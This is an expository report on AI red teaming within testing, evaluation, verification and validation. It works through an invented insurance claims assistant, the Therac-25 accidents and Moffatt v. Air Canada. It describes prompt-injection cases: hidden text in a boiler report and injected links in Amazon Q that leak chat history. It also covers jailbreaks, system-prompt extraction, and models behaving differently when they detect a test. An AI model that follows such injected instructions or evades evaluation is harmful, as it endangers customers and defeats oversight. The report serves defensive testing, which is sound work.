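# Red teaming as testing and validation of AI systems for safety, security and risk

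## What red teaming can contribute to testing and validation

Red teaming is structured testing in which people or programs try to make a system fail, as an adversary or a difficult user would. The name comes from the American military in the 1960s. RAND, a research institute that worked for the armed forces, ran Cold War simulations in which a red team represented the Soviet Union and a blue team the United States. The idea later spread to computer security, where a company asks a red team to break into its network, often without warning the staff who defend it, and the team reports how it got in.

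Testers often attack an AI system just by conversing with it. They type requests, upload documents or write a program that does both thousands of times, and look for an answer or an action that the system should not have produced. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities, often in a controlled environment and together with the system's developers. The *Glossary of Terms* from NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, includes harmful or discriminatory output and unforeseen behaviour among the flaws. Red teaming therefore also looks for failures that occur without an attack, such as a chatbot insulting a customer.

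Red teaming grew faster than any theory of it. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) finds no coherent theoretical foundation, only a common aim that practitioners call coverage, meaning a view of every way a system might do harm. Software engineers have an older and more exact vocabulary for judging whether a product is good enough, and red teaming has to be defined in those terms.

### Testing, evaluation, verification and validation

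Engineers group testing, evaluation, verification and validation under the acronym TEVV. NIST's *Outline* (2025), a plan for a standard on TEVV for AI, defines evaluation most broadly, as any documented, methodical judgement of how far something meets stated criteria. Testing is a strict form of evaluation that measures a defined characteristic by a specified, repeatable procedure. Verification checks that a system meets its written specification, and validation checks that it is fit for its intended use, which requires knowing who will use it and for what. These definitions are still open, and NIST asked for public comments on all four when it published a draft framework, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, in August 2026.

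A system can pass verification and fail validation. In an invented example, an insurer builds a claims assistant around a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to write replies. The assistant reads customers' letters and attachments, looks up their policies and drafts answers. Its specification requires every answer about cover to quote the policy clause that applies. Testers send in sample letters, the assistant quotes the right clause every time, and it passes verification. Then the insurer tries it on real customers. A woman with a flooded kitchen asks whether her policy covers the damage, and the assistant correctly quotes a clause on water damage, with all its exceptions. She takes this for a refusal and drops a valid claim. Other customers do the same. The assistant meets its specification but fails validation, because the insurer wanted people with valid claims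 to get their money.

The insurer will also have requirements for safety, security and risk. *AI Red Teaming* (November 2024), by Spring and Bawa, two officials of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), takes its definitions of safety and security from NIST. A system is safe if, under defined conditions, it does not lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. Security is resistance to intentional, unauthorised acts designed to harm or damage the system. Only the definition of security involves an attacker, so a safety failure can happen even when everyone acts in good faith. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, so a small overpayment every day and a huge one every ten years may pose about the same risk to the insurer.

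One event can affect safety, security and risk at once. Suppose a dishonest repair firm hides white text in its report on a damaged boiler, instructing the insurer's AI assistant to tell the householder that the boiler is safe to relight. If the assistant complies, the firm has taken control of its answer, a family is in danger and the insurer faces a lawsuit.

### The model and the system around it

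The claims assistant includes the language model, the insurer's standing instructions to the model, the policy database, the software that opens attachments, the limits on payments and the clerk who approves large claims.

Attacks can target the model or its surroundings. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with requests it is meant to refuse. Prompt injection hides instructions in material a system reads, so that the system follows them as if its user had given them, as with the white text in the boiler report. A safeguard is any measure that prevents, detects or limits harmful behaviour. It can be inside the model, such as a trained tendency to refuse, or outside it, such as the clerk's signature.

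In one NIST example of a flawed evaluation, an organisation limits its security objective to the model. The results do not reflect the security of the system, because they leave out the infrastructure. MITRE's *AI Red Teaming* (2024), a memo from a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, also counts the AI's supply chain and the people who work with the AI as part of the attack surface.

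Computer-security red teams and AI red teams each tend to test only their own part of a system. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) draws on a review of published work in which no paper reported a computer-security red team exploiting an AI component. AI red teams could test more thoroughly if they also considered the parts of a system that are not AI. The paper therefore proposes treating AI red teaming as a specialised branch of computer-security red teaming. That seems right for the claims assistant, because the boiler attack needs both a model that obeys hidden text and a document reader that passes the text on. A team that knows only one of them could easily miss the attack.

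### CISA's argument that AI testing is software testing

Spring and Bawa argue that AI red teaming is a subset of AI TEVV, and that AI TEVV is a subset of software TEVV, because AI systems are software. AI evaluators should therefore build on four decades of practice instead of setting up a parallel process.

They also define red teaming as "third-party" evaluation, which would exclude an insurer's own staff. Most other definitions are looser. Those from NIST and NTIA have testers working with developers, and the *Glossary of Terms* from OWASP, a software security foundation, requires only that somebody probe the system as an adversary before real attackers do. The looser usage is more sensible, because who finds an attack does not change whether it works. Independence does affect how far an outsider should trust the report, and a law or a buyer may require it, but it is better to record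 it as a fact about the test than to make it part of the definition.

The case for the subset claim rests on three things that people commonly think are unique to AI but that, according to Spring and Bawa, are true of all software.

Software has always had safety risks. One example is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that treated cancer with either electrons or X-rays. Flaws in its software led to several deaths. One flaw was a race condition, an error in which operations run in the wrong order. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) counts six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987 and traces them to more than one software fault. The maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, had also dropped many of the hardware interlocks used in its earlier machines and relied on software instead.

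In March 1986 an operator at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She corrected the letter and quickly confirmed the remaining fields. The radiotherapy machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software could miss a correction made during that time. Her screen showed the corrected prescription as "verified". The patient should have received 180 rads but, according to later simulations, received 16,500 to 25,000. He died five months after the treatment.

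AECL's engineers ran the machine for a day and could not reproduce the fault. One of them reportedly told the clinic that an overdose was impossible. The clinic put the machine back into service, and within days a second patient received a fatal dose. The hospital physicist, Fritz Hager, and the operator then repeated what she had done until they could produce the error, which depended on typing speed. The next day, an AECL engineer could not reproduce it until Hager explained how fast he had to type.

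The story supports the point Spring and Bawa use it to make, since software was killing people long before language models existed. It also shows that the label TEVV guarantees little. AECL carried out a safety analysis in 1983 but apparently left out software errors. The analysis put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion, with no justification. AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, then said under questioning that he meant 2,700 hours of use. In fairness, AECL was ignoring the rules of the older discipline.

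**Software has always needed testing for validity and reliability.** Spring and Bawa give the example of automatic braking in cars. The designers must show that the software can handle unexpected pedestrians, slick roads and drivers who follow too closely, and that the real car behaves as they assumed when designing it. Spring and Bawa concede that AI systems can be more complex, but they regard the concepts and techniques as similar.

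Software has always been partly unpredictable. An AI system may answer the same question differently on different days, so testers often need many trials to catch a fault. Spring and Bawa argue that other software is unpredictable too, because race conditions come and go in any program, cryptography uses randomness on purpose, and in 2021 changing one or a few bytes in what an attacker sent to NGINX, a popular web server, could give that attacker total control of the machine. They also cite Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation that no general method can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour.

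This is the weakest of the three grounds because it conflates different things. Rice's theorem doesn't depend on chance, since it holds even for programs that do exactly the same thing every time. It rules out only a method that works for all programs, so engineers can still prove things about a particular program if it is small and clean enough, and they do so for some critical software. According to NIST, such formal verification is not generally achievable for large AI models. The theorem therefore applies to both brake software and chatbots, but proving things about individual programs is a practical option only for some conventional software.

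### What carries over when the input is language

If AI is software, then AI testing is a kind of software testing, but this does not mean that existing software testing methods are enough. Bicycles and aircraft are both vehicles, yet the methods for testing a bicycle are not enough for an aircraft.

The insurer needs written requirements, repeatable procedures, records of what failed and new tests after every change, just as AECL did. It also needs to assess the whole system. The Therac-25's predecessor, the Therac-20, contained the same fault that killed the patients in Tyler, but its hardware circuits kept the beam from turning on, and the fault only blew fuses. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a property of the system in which software runs, not of the software itself. The same holds for a language model, which may be harmless in a system that only drafts letters and dangerous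 in one that pays out money.

Even incomplete specifications are an old problem. Leveson and Turner judge that most computer-related accidents come from errors in the requirements, such as omissions and unforeseen conditions, and that the Therac-25 was unusual in having coding errors at all. This history supports CISA's case more than the argument from randomness does.

The designers of a braking system can list the quantities that matter, such as speed, distance and road grip, and choose test cases across the range of each, but nobody can make such a list for an AI system that handles customers' letters to an insurer. NIST adds that some requirements are hard to turn into testable criteria ("treat the customer fairly" would be one), and that the standard method of testing each component separately, then the connections between them, works poorly when one component is a model whose behaviour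 is hard to predict. Some characteristics of systems built on large language models probably cannot be established with complete certainty.

Red teaming is useful in this gap because a tester can look for failures that no requirement mentions. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), however, argues that what AI companies call red teaming is not the security practice of that name, and that its proper equivalent under TEVV is stress testing, a verification technique that tries edge cases. That description fits half of what red teams do. If the insurer has written "never disclose another customer's file" and a tester extracts a file, the system has failed verification. But if a tester asks whether it is safe to sleep in a house with a cracked ceiling and the assistant says yes, the answer may break no written requirement, because the specification covers only insurance questions.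 That finding bears on validation, and the insurer's next step is to write the missing requirement.

People with no training in attack are often good at producing such surprises. *Reality Check* (2025) recommends bringing in members of the public to find "off-label" uses, and failures across languages and cultures, that experts do not anticipate. In an earlier case, Frank Borger, a physicist in Chicago, noticed that the fuses on his Therac-20 blew whenever a new class of students arrived. The students made mistakes that no experienced operator would make, and by investigating them he found the fault that his machine shared with the Therac-25.

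Even the most inventive red team will miss some problems. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) follows CISA in treating red teaming as part of TEVV but calls for testing to cover second-order effects as well, such as changes in how people behave after months of use. If the insurer's clerks gradually stop reading the drafts they sign, the system loses a safeguard. A two-week campaign of attacks would probably not reveal that loss, so the insurer would have to watch the clerks at work.

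### What one failure proves, and what none proves

Suppose an insurer claims that its assistant never discloses one customer's file to another. A tester who gets the assistant to disclose a file, records the conditions and reproduces the disclosure has refuted the claim, however many other times the assistant answers correctly. A claim that disclosure is rare would survive, and testing it would mean estimating a rate. A tester who tries for a month without success has shown only that their own attempts failed on that version of the system. This is evidence for the claim but not proof, and its strength depends on how likely those attempts were to produce a disclosure if the assistant were capable of one.

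AECL, which made the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine, took the lack of observed failures as evidence that the machine was safe. The machine in Tyler, Texas, had treated more than 500 patients over two years before the first accident there, and the engineers who then looked for a fault found nothing. The fault had been in the software the whole time. Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, settled the matter by reproducing the malfunction in a way that anyone could repeat, including AECL.

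A clean result may mean even less with current AI models. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. AECL's machine, by contrast, behaved the same way whether or not an engineer was in the room. According to MITRE, once a red team has finished and the developer has fixed what it found, the developer can claim at most that the system is "safer" in the areas the team investigated.

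## Writing safety, security and risk requirements that can be tested

Before a tester can refute the claim that an assistant "treats personal data responsibly", someone has to define an irresponsible answer. The claim that it never discloses one customer's file to another needs no such definition, because everyone can recognise a disclosure.

Most published safety and security tests of AI agents have vague requirements or none. An agent is a language model that can act through other software, for instance by cancelling a booking, and a benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, reviewed 80 safety and security benchmarks for agents. They found no stated requirement in 61 per cent. Another 24 per cent gave only a goal, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word. About 9 per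 cent contained rules that a reader could check against a record of the agent's actions. One such rule forbids an airline's agent to help with a cancellation once the passenger has flown any part of the journey.

Without a written rule, a test can contradict itself. Hong and colleagues tried to work out the rules behind a benchmark for agents that manage sales contacts. In one task the agent should refuse, for privacy reasons, to say whether a potential customer qualifies, but in another it should answer an almost identical question, so no single rule fits both tasks.

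The insurer therefore has to write down its requirements before anyone attacks the claims assistant. It also has to know which concern safety and which concern security, because the two usually need different tests. The terms themselves offer little guidance because, according to the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025), researchers, policymakers and practitioners still define both inconsistently.

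### What separates safety from security

*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compares the two fields by what they protect, what threats they assume, how they frame the problem, and how governance and liability work.

Safety work protects a system's environment from the system, and security work protects the system from its environment, particularly from hostile people. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) takes this distinction from the researchers Bloomfield and Rushby. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both ideas, as does the Russian *bezopasnost*. Qi and colleagues write that this ambiguity mattered in nuclear diplomacy. American officials had to make clear which of the two they meant, because they could share safety techniques with other countries more easily than security techniques, which might expose weak points at home.

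The difference in what each field protects also explains a long-running dispute about jailbreaks. Critics point out that when a jailbroken model explains how to build a bomb, the instructions are usually too naive to be useful, so nobody is in danger. Qi and colleagues answer that the refusal is itself a property of the system, and that breaking it is a security failure even if the resulting answer is useless. This seems right for the insurer. A tester who gets the claims assistant to write pirate poems against its instructions has harmed nobody, but has learned that the assistant can be made to break its instructions, and the next tester may use the same trick to move money.

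The second dimension is the threat model, a statement of who attacks and with what access, effort and aim. Safety work has mostly assumed that nobody attacks, and deals with unusual inputs, badly specified goals and overconfident models. Security work assumes that an attacker is looking for the weakest point and will try again after each failure. A model can therefore refuse nearly every harmful request from ordinary users and still give in to a determined attacker. Qi and colleagues insist that this security failure does not cancel the safety result. They also admit that some cases are hard to classify, because some people provoke a chatbot out of curiosity or for fun, as happened to Microsoft's Tay in 2016.

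Institutions also treat safety and security separately. In aviation, safety rules cover the aircraft and how crews operate it, while security means screening passengers and reinforcing cockpit doors. Rules for one don't necessarily cover the other. Medical device makers in the United States already had to manage safety risks when the Food and Drug Administration issued guidance in 2014 to make sure they also considered cybersecurity, and legislation followed in 2022. AI developers show a similar imbalance. Qi and colleagues searched a technical report on one of Meta's Llama models and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, never in a passage about AI security.

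Liability may differ too. If an American company installs no guardrails and its model causes tangible harm, a court could hold it liable. If the company followed best practice and a user bypassed the guardrails to do harm, the user's act might break the causal link between the company and the harm. Qi and colleagues are very tentative about this, and add that the industry has no settled best practice against such attacks, which makes it even harder to blame a developer. This should not reassure the insurer much, because the person harmed in the boiler attack is a customer who played no part in it.

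### Average loss and worst loss

The remaining dimension, problem framing, has a mathematical form. Let *L(x)* be the money the insurer loses when the assistant reads letter *x*, and let *p(x)* be the probability that an ordinary letter is *x*. A developer who worries about accidents chooses the design with the smallest average loss:

average loss = Σ *p(x)* · *L(x)*, summed over all letters *x*

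An attacker does not draw letters at random. He picks the one that does the most damage, so *p(x)* drops out. If *A* is the set of letters that he is able to send, the developer should choose the design with the smallest worst loss:

worst loss = max *L(a)*, taken over all letters *a* in *A*

Mathematicians call this second problem minimax, because it minimises a maximum.

The two criteria can rank the same designs in opposite orders. Suppose one version of the assistant wrongly pays out 10,000 euros on one letter in a million and makes no other mistakes, so its average loss is one cent per letter. A second version overpays by 5 euros on one letter in a hundred, so its average loss is five cents. On ordinary post, the first version loses a fifth as much. But Qi and colleagues point out that an attacker who controls the route to a one-in-a-million failure can trigger it every time. An attacker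 who discovers the letter that fools the first version can collect 10,000 euros each time he sends it, whereas the second version never loses more than 5 euros on a letter.

Past accidents are a fair guide to future ones because customers' mistakes change slowly, so the insurer can learn a lot about the average from a large sample of old letters. It can learn much less about attackers from that sample, because they change their methods. Scoring also differs, since security researchers often discard a defence after one successful attack, while a safety team may accept a failure that is rare enough.

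Qi and colleagues distinguish safety from security a little too neatly when they associate safety with the average case and security with the worst case. They concede that probability estimates can miss rare disasters. Leveson, in *A Systems Approach to Safety and Cybersecurity*, defines a hazard as a system state that leads to a loss when combined with worst-case conditions in the system's environment, so safety engineers consider worst cases too.

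The minimax formula is also hard to apply, because for a system that reads natural language the set *A* contains every text anybody could write. No team can search all of it, so the largest loss the testers cause is only a lower bound on the true maximum. A worst-case requirement becomes testable once its author limits the attacker by stating what the attacker knows, what they can access and how long they have. It is better to treat the two formulas as two ways of writing a requirement than as definitions of safety and security, and to choose between them case by case.

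The choice matters because improving one number can worsen the other. Qi and colleagues describe several technical conflicts. In adversarial training, developers attack a model during training and teach it to answer correctly anyway. In randomised smoothing, a program adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes the most common answer. Both methods make a model harder to fool, but they can also reduce its accuracy on ordinary inputs, which can make it less safe to use. Qi and colleagues also cite Moayeri and others, who found a trade-off between resisting attacks and coping with natural changes in the data, such as unfamiliar conditions.

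Qi and colleagues' other example is watermarking, which places a hidden signal in AI-generated text or images so that software can recognise them. A watermark helps as long as nobody tries to remove it, but an attacker who knows enough about the system can, at least in theory, replace a watermarked text with one that has the same meaning and no watermark. They warn that legislators who adopt watermarking because it works well on average may also expect it to work in the worst case, where it does badly.

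It is uncertain how far the clashes extend to a claims assistant, because the experiments on adversarial training and smoothing mostly used image classifiers, and Qi and colleagues give no figures for the trade-off in language models. In one study that found no clash, Hong and colleagues put simple rule checks around agents in three benchmarks, and the agents completed as many tasks as before or more. The insurer can still avoid a misleading combined score by writing one requirement for ordinary use and another for attacks, and never averaging the two results.

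### Where to draw the boundary

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish the two by intent. They define AI safety as avoiding *unintended* harm despite uncertainty about inputs, goals, training data and conditions of use. AI security is resilience against *intentional* attacks, so that the system protects its secrets (confidentiality), works without unauthorised interference (integrity) and remains usable (availability).

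They explain the distinction with a message from Alice to Bob. Noise on the line may garble the message, so Alice adds a checksum, a short number computed from the text. Bob recomputes it and compares the results. This catches accidents but does not stop Eve, who can change the message and compute a new checksum to match. To stop Eve, Alice needs a message authentication code, which also depends on a secret key that only she and Bob know. Bob's procedure is almost the same in both cases, but a thousand successful tests on a noisy line would not show whether it stops Eve. Similarly, testing the claims assistant on ordinary letters does not show whether it can withstand a letter written by an attacker.

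Intent is useful for choosing a test, but it is a poor way to classify failures. Suppose a customer openly asks the assistant how to burn down his kitchen so that it looks like an accident, and the assistant tells him. He used no trick, and the system suffered no damage. The assistant helped to harm people and property outside the system, which makes this a safety failure on the first of the four dimensions. Lin and colleagues list harmful instructions from chatbots under safety and intentional misuse under security, and this case is both because the customer meant harm.

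Hong and colleagues raise a related difficulty, which is that the same requirement can concern either safety or security. An attack or an honest mistake can break the rule that refunds above 50 dollars require approval. Whether the rule is a safety or a security requirement depends on which of the two its author is worried about, not on its wording. Hong and colleagues conclude that forcing each requirement into one category "obscures more than it clarifies". It may also be impossible to establish intent after a failure. If a strange sentence in a customer's letter triggers a payment, the insurer may never learn whether the customer planted it or copied it innocently from a website. A tester, however, always knows whether she is playing an honest customer or a thief, so the insurer should label its tests by intent and allow one requirement to have tests of both kinds.

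Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, starts from the harm instead. In safety engineering, a hazard is a condition that can lead to harm. A threat is an event that can damage a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Since such damage can hurt people, a threat can be a kind of hazard. Khlaaf infers that, if harm is the main concern, a safety framework can "often subsume threat models". The team lists everything that could hurt people or property, including attackers.

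Her procedure builds on a standard of the US Department of Defense. For each hazard, the team picks a severity, from catastrophic (such as a death) down to minor, and a frequency, from frequent down to improbable. Together these give a hazard risk index. In one of her examples, a program that looks for skin cancer was trained on too few images of darker skin, so it may miss a cancer. She rates this hazard critical and probable. The team then adds safeguards and recalculates the index, repeating this until no unacceptable risk is left. The safeguards become the safety requirements.

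Others have moved in the same direction. Leveson's general definition of safety covers both inadvertent and intentional losses. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) uses definitions from the chip company NVIDIA to separate safety from security, then studies security through its effects on users.

A single list would help the insurer because the boiler attack would appear on it once, with its cause and its victim side by side, and nobody could leave it to another department. But the list also needs an estimate of how often each hazard occurs, and for attacks the past is a poor guide. A hidden instruction that nobody has thought of yet has a frequency of zero until someone publishes it, and then a hundred people might try it in a week. Khlaaf calls estimating failure probabilities in AI systems an open problem, and says the difficulty of setting a tolerable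 level of risk is a major limit on bringing safety methods to AI.

The ranking can also give early steps of an attack too low a priority. A stranger who learns how the assistant's payment checks work has hurt nobody yet, so the leak may get a low severity rating and be addressed last, while he prepares the second step. Khlaaf's framework does cover the insurer's assets, including information, and a careful analyst would trace the leak to the harm it could eventually cause. But the history of medical devices suggests that people rarely do this unprompted.

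Khlaaf's claim, which she qualifies with "often", therefore holds for collecting hazards and comparing their consequences, but it does not remove the need for a threat model. Once the insurer has listed "a document makes the assistant pay the wrong person", it still has to specify who wrote the document and what that person knew.

### Three failures, sorted

Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer with no attacker involved. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned a passenger, Jake Moffatt, who asked the chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying the ticket. But the airline did not allow applications after travel, as another page of its website stated. Moffatt bought two flights, applied within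 the 90 days and got no refund.

Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information its chatbot provided. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that a company must take reasonable care that its statements are accurate, whether they appear on a static page or come from a chatbot, and that customers need not check one part of a website against another. It awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

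Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked, so the decision does not establish that a language model invented a policy, though people often cite the case as an example of that. The failure can be classified without knowing how the chatbot worked. A customer asked an honest question, got a false answer and lost money. This is a safety failure but not a security failure if safety covers property as well as life and health. If safety covers only bodily harm, it is neither.

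A leaked system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives to a model, is close to the opposite case. Qi and colleagues report that attackers extracted many system prompts from custom versions of ChatGPT. Companies may want to keep these prompts secret because writing a good one takes work, or because they contain private examples. If a competitor copies the insurer's instructions, no customer is harmed and only security has failed. But if the instructions contain a real customer's medical history, the leak also harms that customer, which makes it a safety problem too.

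In a third group of failures, an attack on the system harms the person using it. Qi and colleagues cite a 2024 demonstration by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, in which injected text made Amazon's business assistant Q produce malicious links. A user who clicked one would have sent the chat history to the attacker's server. The false advice about the boiler belongs in this group too. Qi and colleagues describe a causal chain in such cases that begins with a security failure and ends with a harm that safety work is meant to prevent. A team that records only the prompt injection may underrate the danger, while one that records only the bad advice may try to fix the problem by teaching the model about boilers.

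Risk applies across these categories because it does not depend on the cause. Air Canada could easily afford 812 dollars for one wrong answer, but giving the same answer to thousands of bereaved passengers would have been much more serious.

### The insurer's three requirements

The insurer now plans to let its claims assistant pay refunds, in addition to reading customers' documents and answering questions. The insurer first writes one requirement of each kind.

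| | S1: safety | C1: security | R1: risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Dangerous medical advice in at most 1 in 1,000 conversations that mention symptoms | No outsider's document may cause a payment or disclosure | Expected wrongful refunds of at most 20,000 euros a month |
| Scope | Conversations in which a customer mentions a symptom | Every document written outside the insurer, including by customers | Every refund the assistant pays |
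| Conditions | Ordinary customers, no attacker | Informed testers with 40 hours | A normal month of claims, including mistakes, fraud and attacks |
| Measure | Share of these conversations in which doctors find dangerous advice | Number of payments or disclosures caused by instructions in a document | Number of wrongful refunds times their average size |
| Pass mark | At most 1 in 1,000 | None | At most 20,000 euros |
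| Owner | Chief medical adviser | Head of information security | Finance director |

Safety, security and risk requirements all differ from an ordinary system requirement, which describes what the product should do. In Khlaaf's example of a self-driving car, a system requirement is that the car should move into the right lane before a turn. The matching safety requirement is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. The car could meet the system requirement while causing a crash. For the same reason, Khlaaf rejects the common definition of AI safety as agreement with human values, because a system can do exactly what well-meaning people wanted and still hurt someone.

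The scope row comes from another idea in car engineering, the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which a system should work properly. A car that drives safely on a motorway in clear weather may be dangerous in a city or in snow. Khlaaf argues that assessing a general-purpose model for every conceivable use is intractable, but assessing it for a stated use is possible. In their review, Hong and colleagues similarly found that the only benchmarks with general, checkable rules were for agents with a narrow job. The insurer has to consider claims and refunds, but it can ignore most of what its language model could do elsewhere.

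S1 covers only conversations "that mention symptoms", and this restriction matters. Suppose that only 1 conversation in 50 mentions symptoms, because most customers write about windscreens and burst pipes. A limit of 1 in 1,000 across all conversations would then permit dangerous advice in 1 of every 20 conversations about symptoms. The insurer also has to define "dangerous", and settles on advice that could lead a reasonable customer to put off urgent care or to injure themselves. It asks two doctors to read each conversation separately, and a third to decide when they disagree.

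The pass mark of S1 is harder to defend. If 10,000 conversations a month mention symptoms, the requirement allows ten dangerous answers a month. In the later *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf describes a risk threshold as the exposure that a society or an individual is willing to withstand. Here the customers bear the danger, but nobody has asked them how much they would accept. The insurer can't derive the right figure from a formula, but it can record its reasons for choosing one and let outsiders dispute them. One reason might be that its telephone staff give dangerous advice at least as often. If the insurer picks a rate only because the current model meets it, the requirement describes the model without setting a limit on it.

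C1 has a flaw that appears only in testing. Taken literally, it would forbid the assistant to do its job, because a plumber's invoice is an outsider's document and the insurer wants invoices to lead to payments. The insurer therefore specifies that a document "causes" a payment or disclosure if instructions in the document lead to one that the insurer's own rules would not allow. Testers can check this by submitting the document with and without the instruction, keeping all the facts the same. If the assistant pays only when the instruction is present, the instruction caused the payment. Because the assistant's answers vary, testers should submit each version several times.

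A forged invoice with no hidden instruction does not violate C1. It misleads the assistant about the facts, as it might mislead a clerk, and insurers have long dealt with that kind of fraud. The resulting payment still counts towards R1.

The conditions of C1 define the set of attacks, which the minimax formula left open. The testers are "informed", meaning that they know the assistant's standing instructions and its safeguards, but they have no password or other inside access and can only submit documents. The team has 40 hours in total, and the assistant passes C1 only if the team causes no forbidden payment or disclosure. Even if the assistant passes, a criminal with four months may succeed where the team failed.

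This requirement allows no successes, whereas S1 allows one failure in a thousand, because a cautious business needs to know whether it can rule certain actions out, and Hong and colleagues argue that knowing how an agent *usually* behaves is not enough for that. In one customer-service benchmark, replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5 reduced the share of runs that broke a safety or security requirement from 52 to 20 per cent, which is a large improvement but does not rule breaches out. Ordinary program code can rule out breaches of many requirements, which a better model cannot. Hong and colleagues judged that such code could enforce 74 per cent of the requirements they analysed in three benchmarks, mostly through simple checks before an action takes place. The insurer's payment software, for instance, could reject any refund to an account that does not belong to the policyholder, no matter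 what the model had read.

R1 is about an average in euros. The expected monthly loss is the number of wrongful refunds in a month times their average size, summed over all causes. A hundred wrongful refunds of 200 euros every month average 20,000 euros a month, and so does a single one of 240,000 euros every year. If the insurer can easily absorb the first but not the second, it should add a limit for any single month. Auditors can measure losses from honest errors and common kinds of fraud by checking a random sample of refunds against the policies and scaling up the result. This doesn't work for an attack that hasn't happened yet, so the insurer has to assume a frequency. The finance director should therefore see the assumed figure separately, and know how large it could become before the total passes 20,000 euros.

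One event can count under several requirements or under none. If hidden text in a letter produces an improper refund of 300 euros, the assistant fails C1, but the loss is well within what R1 allows. If the assistant misreads a date and overpays by the same amount, the error counts only under R1. The boiler attack could kill a family, yet it breaks none of the three requirements, because the hidden text causes no payment or disclosure and nobody in the conversation has mentioned a symptom. The insurer needs a further requirement for dangerous advice about the home.

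S1, C1 and R1 also leave a gap, because an assistant that refuses every request passes all three with perfect scores. It gives no medical advice, discloses nothing and pays no wrongful refunds, but it also fails every customer with a valid claim. The insurer therefore has to test these limits together with the system requirement that people who are owed money get it.

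## Planning and running one campaign for all three domains

The insurer has set limits on dangerous medical advice (S1), on payments and disclosures caused by instructions in outsiders' documents (C1) and on wrongful refunds (R1). Testing all three in a single campaign, meaning a planned effort to test one particular system, keeps the results about the same system. If one team tested in March and another in May, somebody would probably have changed the assistant in between. A single campaign is also cheaper, because the testers share one setup and one set of records. They cannot share all their tests, however, so much of the planning is working out which test checks which requirement.

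### Two levels and seven stages

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* divides red teaming into two levels. Model-level red teaming explores the language model on its own to find the limits of its abilities and the unusual inputs on which it fails. System-level red teaming also covers the software, people and decisions around the model, and continues through seven stages of the system's life: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement.

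At inception, the team asks whether the problem needs AI and what the system must never do. During design, it looks for parts that could interact badly and ways people might rely on the system too much. At the data stage, it asks who is missing from the data and who could tamper with it. In development, it examines borrowed code and the tools used to build the system, and at deployment it checks whether staff can safely undo a failed update. During maintenance, it looks for slower problems, such as declining accuracy or alarms that go off so often that staff ignore them. Retiring the system also carries risks, because old customer data still needs protection and people may expect the replacement to behave like the old system.

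*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* criticizes AI companies for mostly testing things they have already built. At the inception of the claims assistant, a tester could have asked why a language model should pay refunds at all, when it could prepare them for a clerk to approve. A tester who attacks the finished assistant is unlikely to raise that question. But the seven stages broaden the term "red teaming" to cover most of good management. A second tester can't reproduce an objection to the business plan the way she could reproduce a leaked file. The insurer should hold such reviews but record them separately from its attack results.

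Model testers and system testers can help each other. If model testers find that the model follows instructions in hidden text, system testers can trace every route by which such text might reach it. Model testers can focus on photographs if system testers learn that most customers send photographs of their documents.

Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025), in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, also want testers to look beyond the model. They think the many conference papers on red teaming language models do not, taken together, address the right problems. They would put clear product safety specifications ahead of abstract social biases or ethical principles, and imitate what real attackers might do. They also want researchers to study deployed systems, partly because a company can defend a deployed system in ways that a bare model does not allow, such as detecting and banning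 malicious users. If a fraudster needs 200 attempts to fool the claims assistant, a test of the model alone would count the last attempt as a success, but the insurer might have blocked him after the tenth. He might avoid the block by submitting each document under a different name, so the testers should try that too.

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) warns that thinking of threats mainly as hostile people overlooks the everyday harms that different kinds of users experience. For instance, the assistant might reject more claims from customers who write in broken sentences, even with no attacker involved. Wang and colleagues would put an abstract principle like "treat people fairly" second, but the insurer can turn it into a product specification by requiring that two letters with the same facts, one fluent and one clumsy, lead to the same decision. Their priorities are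 sensible if the insurer asks a wide range of customers what could go wrong before it finishes the specification. Otherwise the testers will check only the harms that the specification's writers happened to think of.

### Setting up the campaign

Much of the published procedure for such a campaign comes from companies that build large models. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) described how OpenAI had worked with outside testers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. OpenAI chose testers to suit its open questions and threat models, decided which version of the system they would test, gave them instructions and an interface, and turned their results into repeatable tests.

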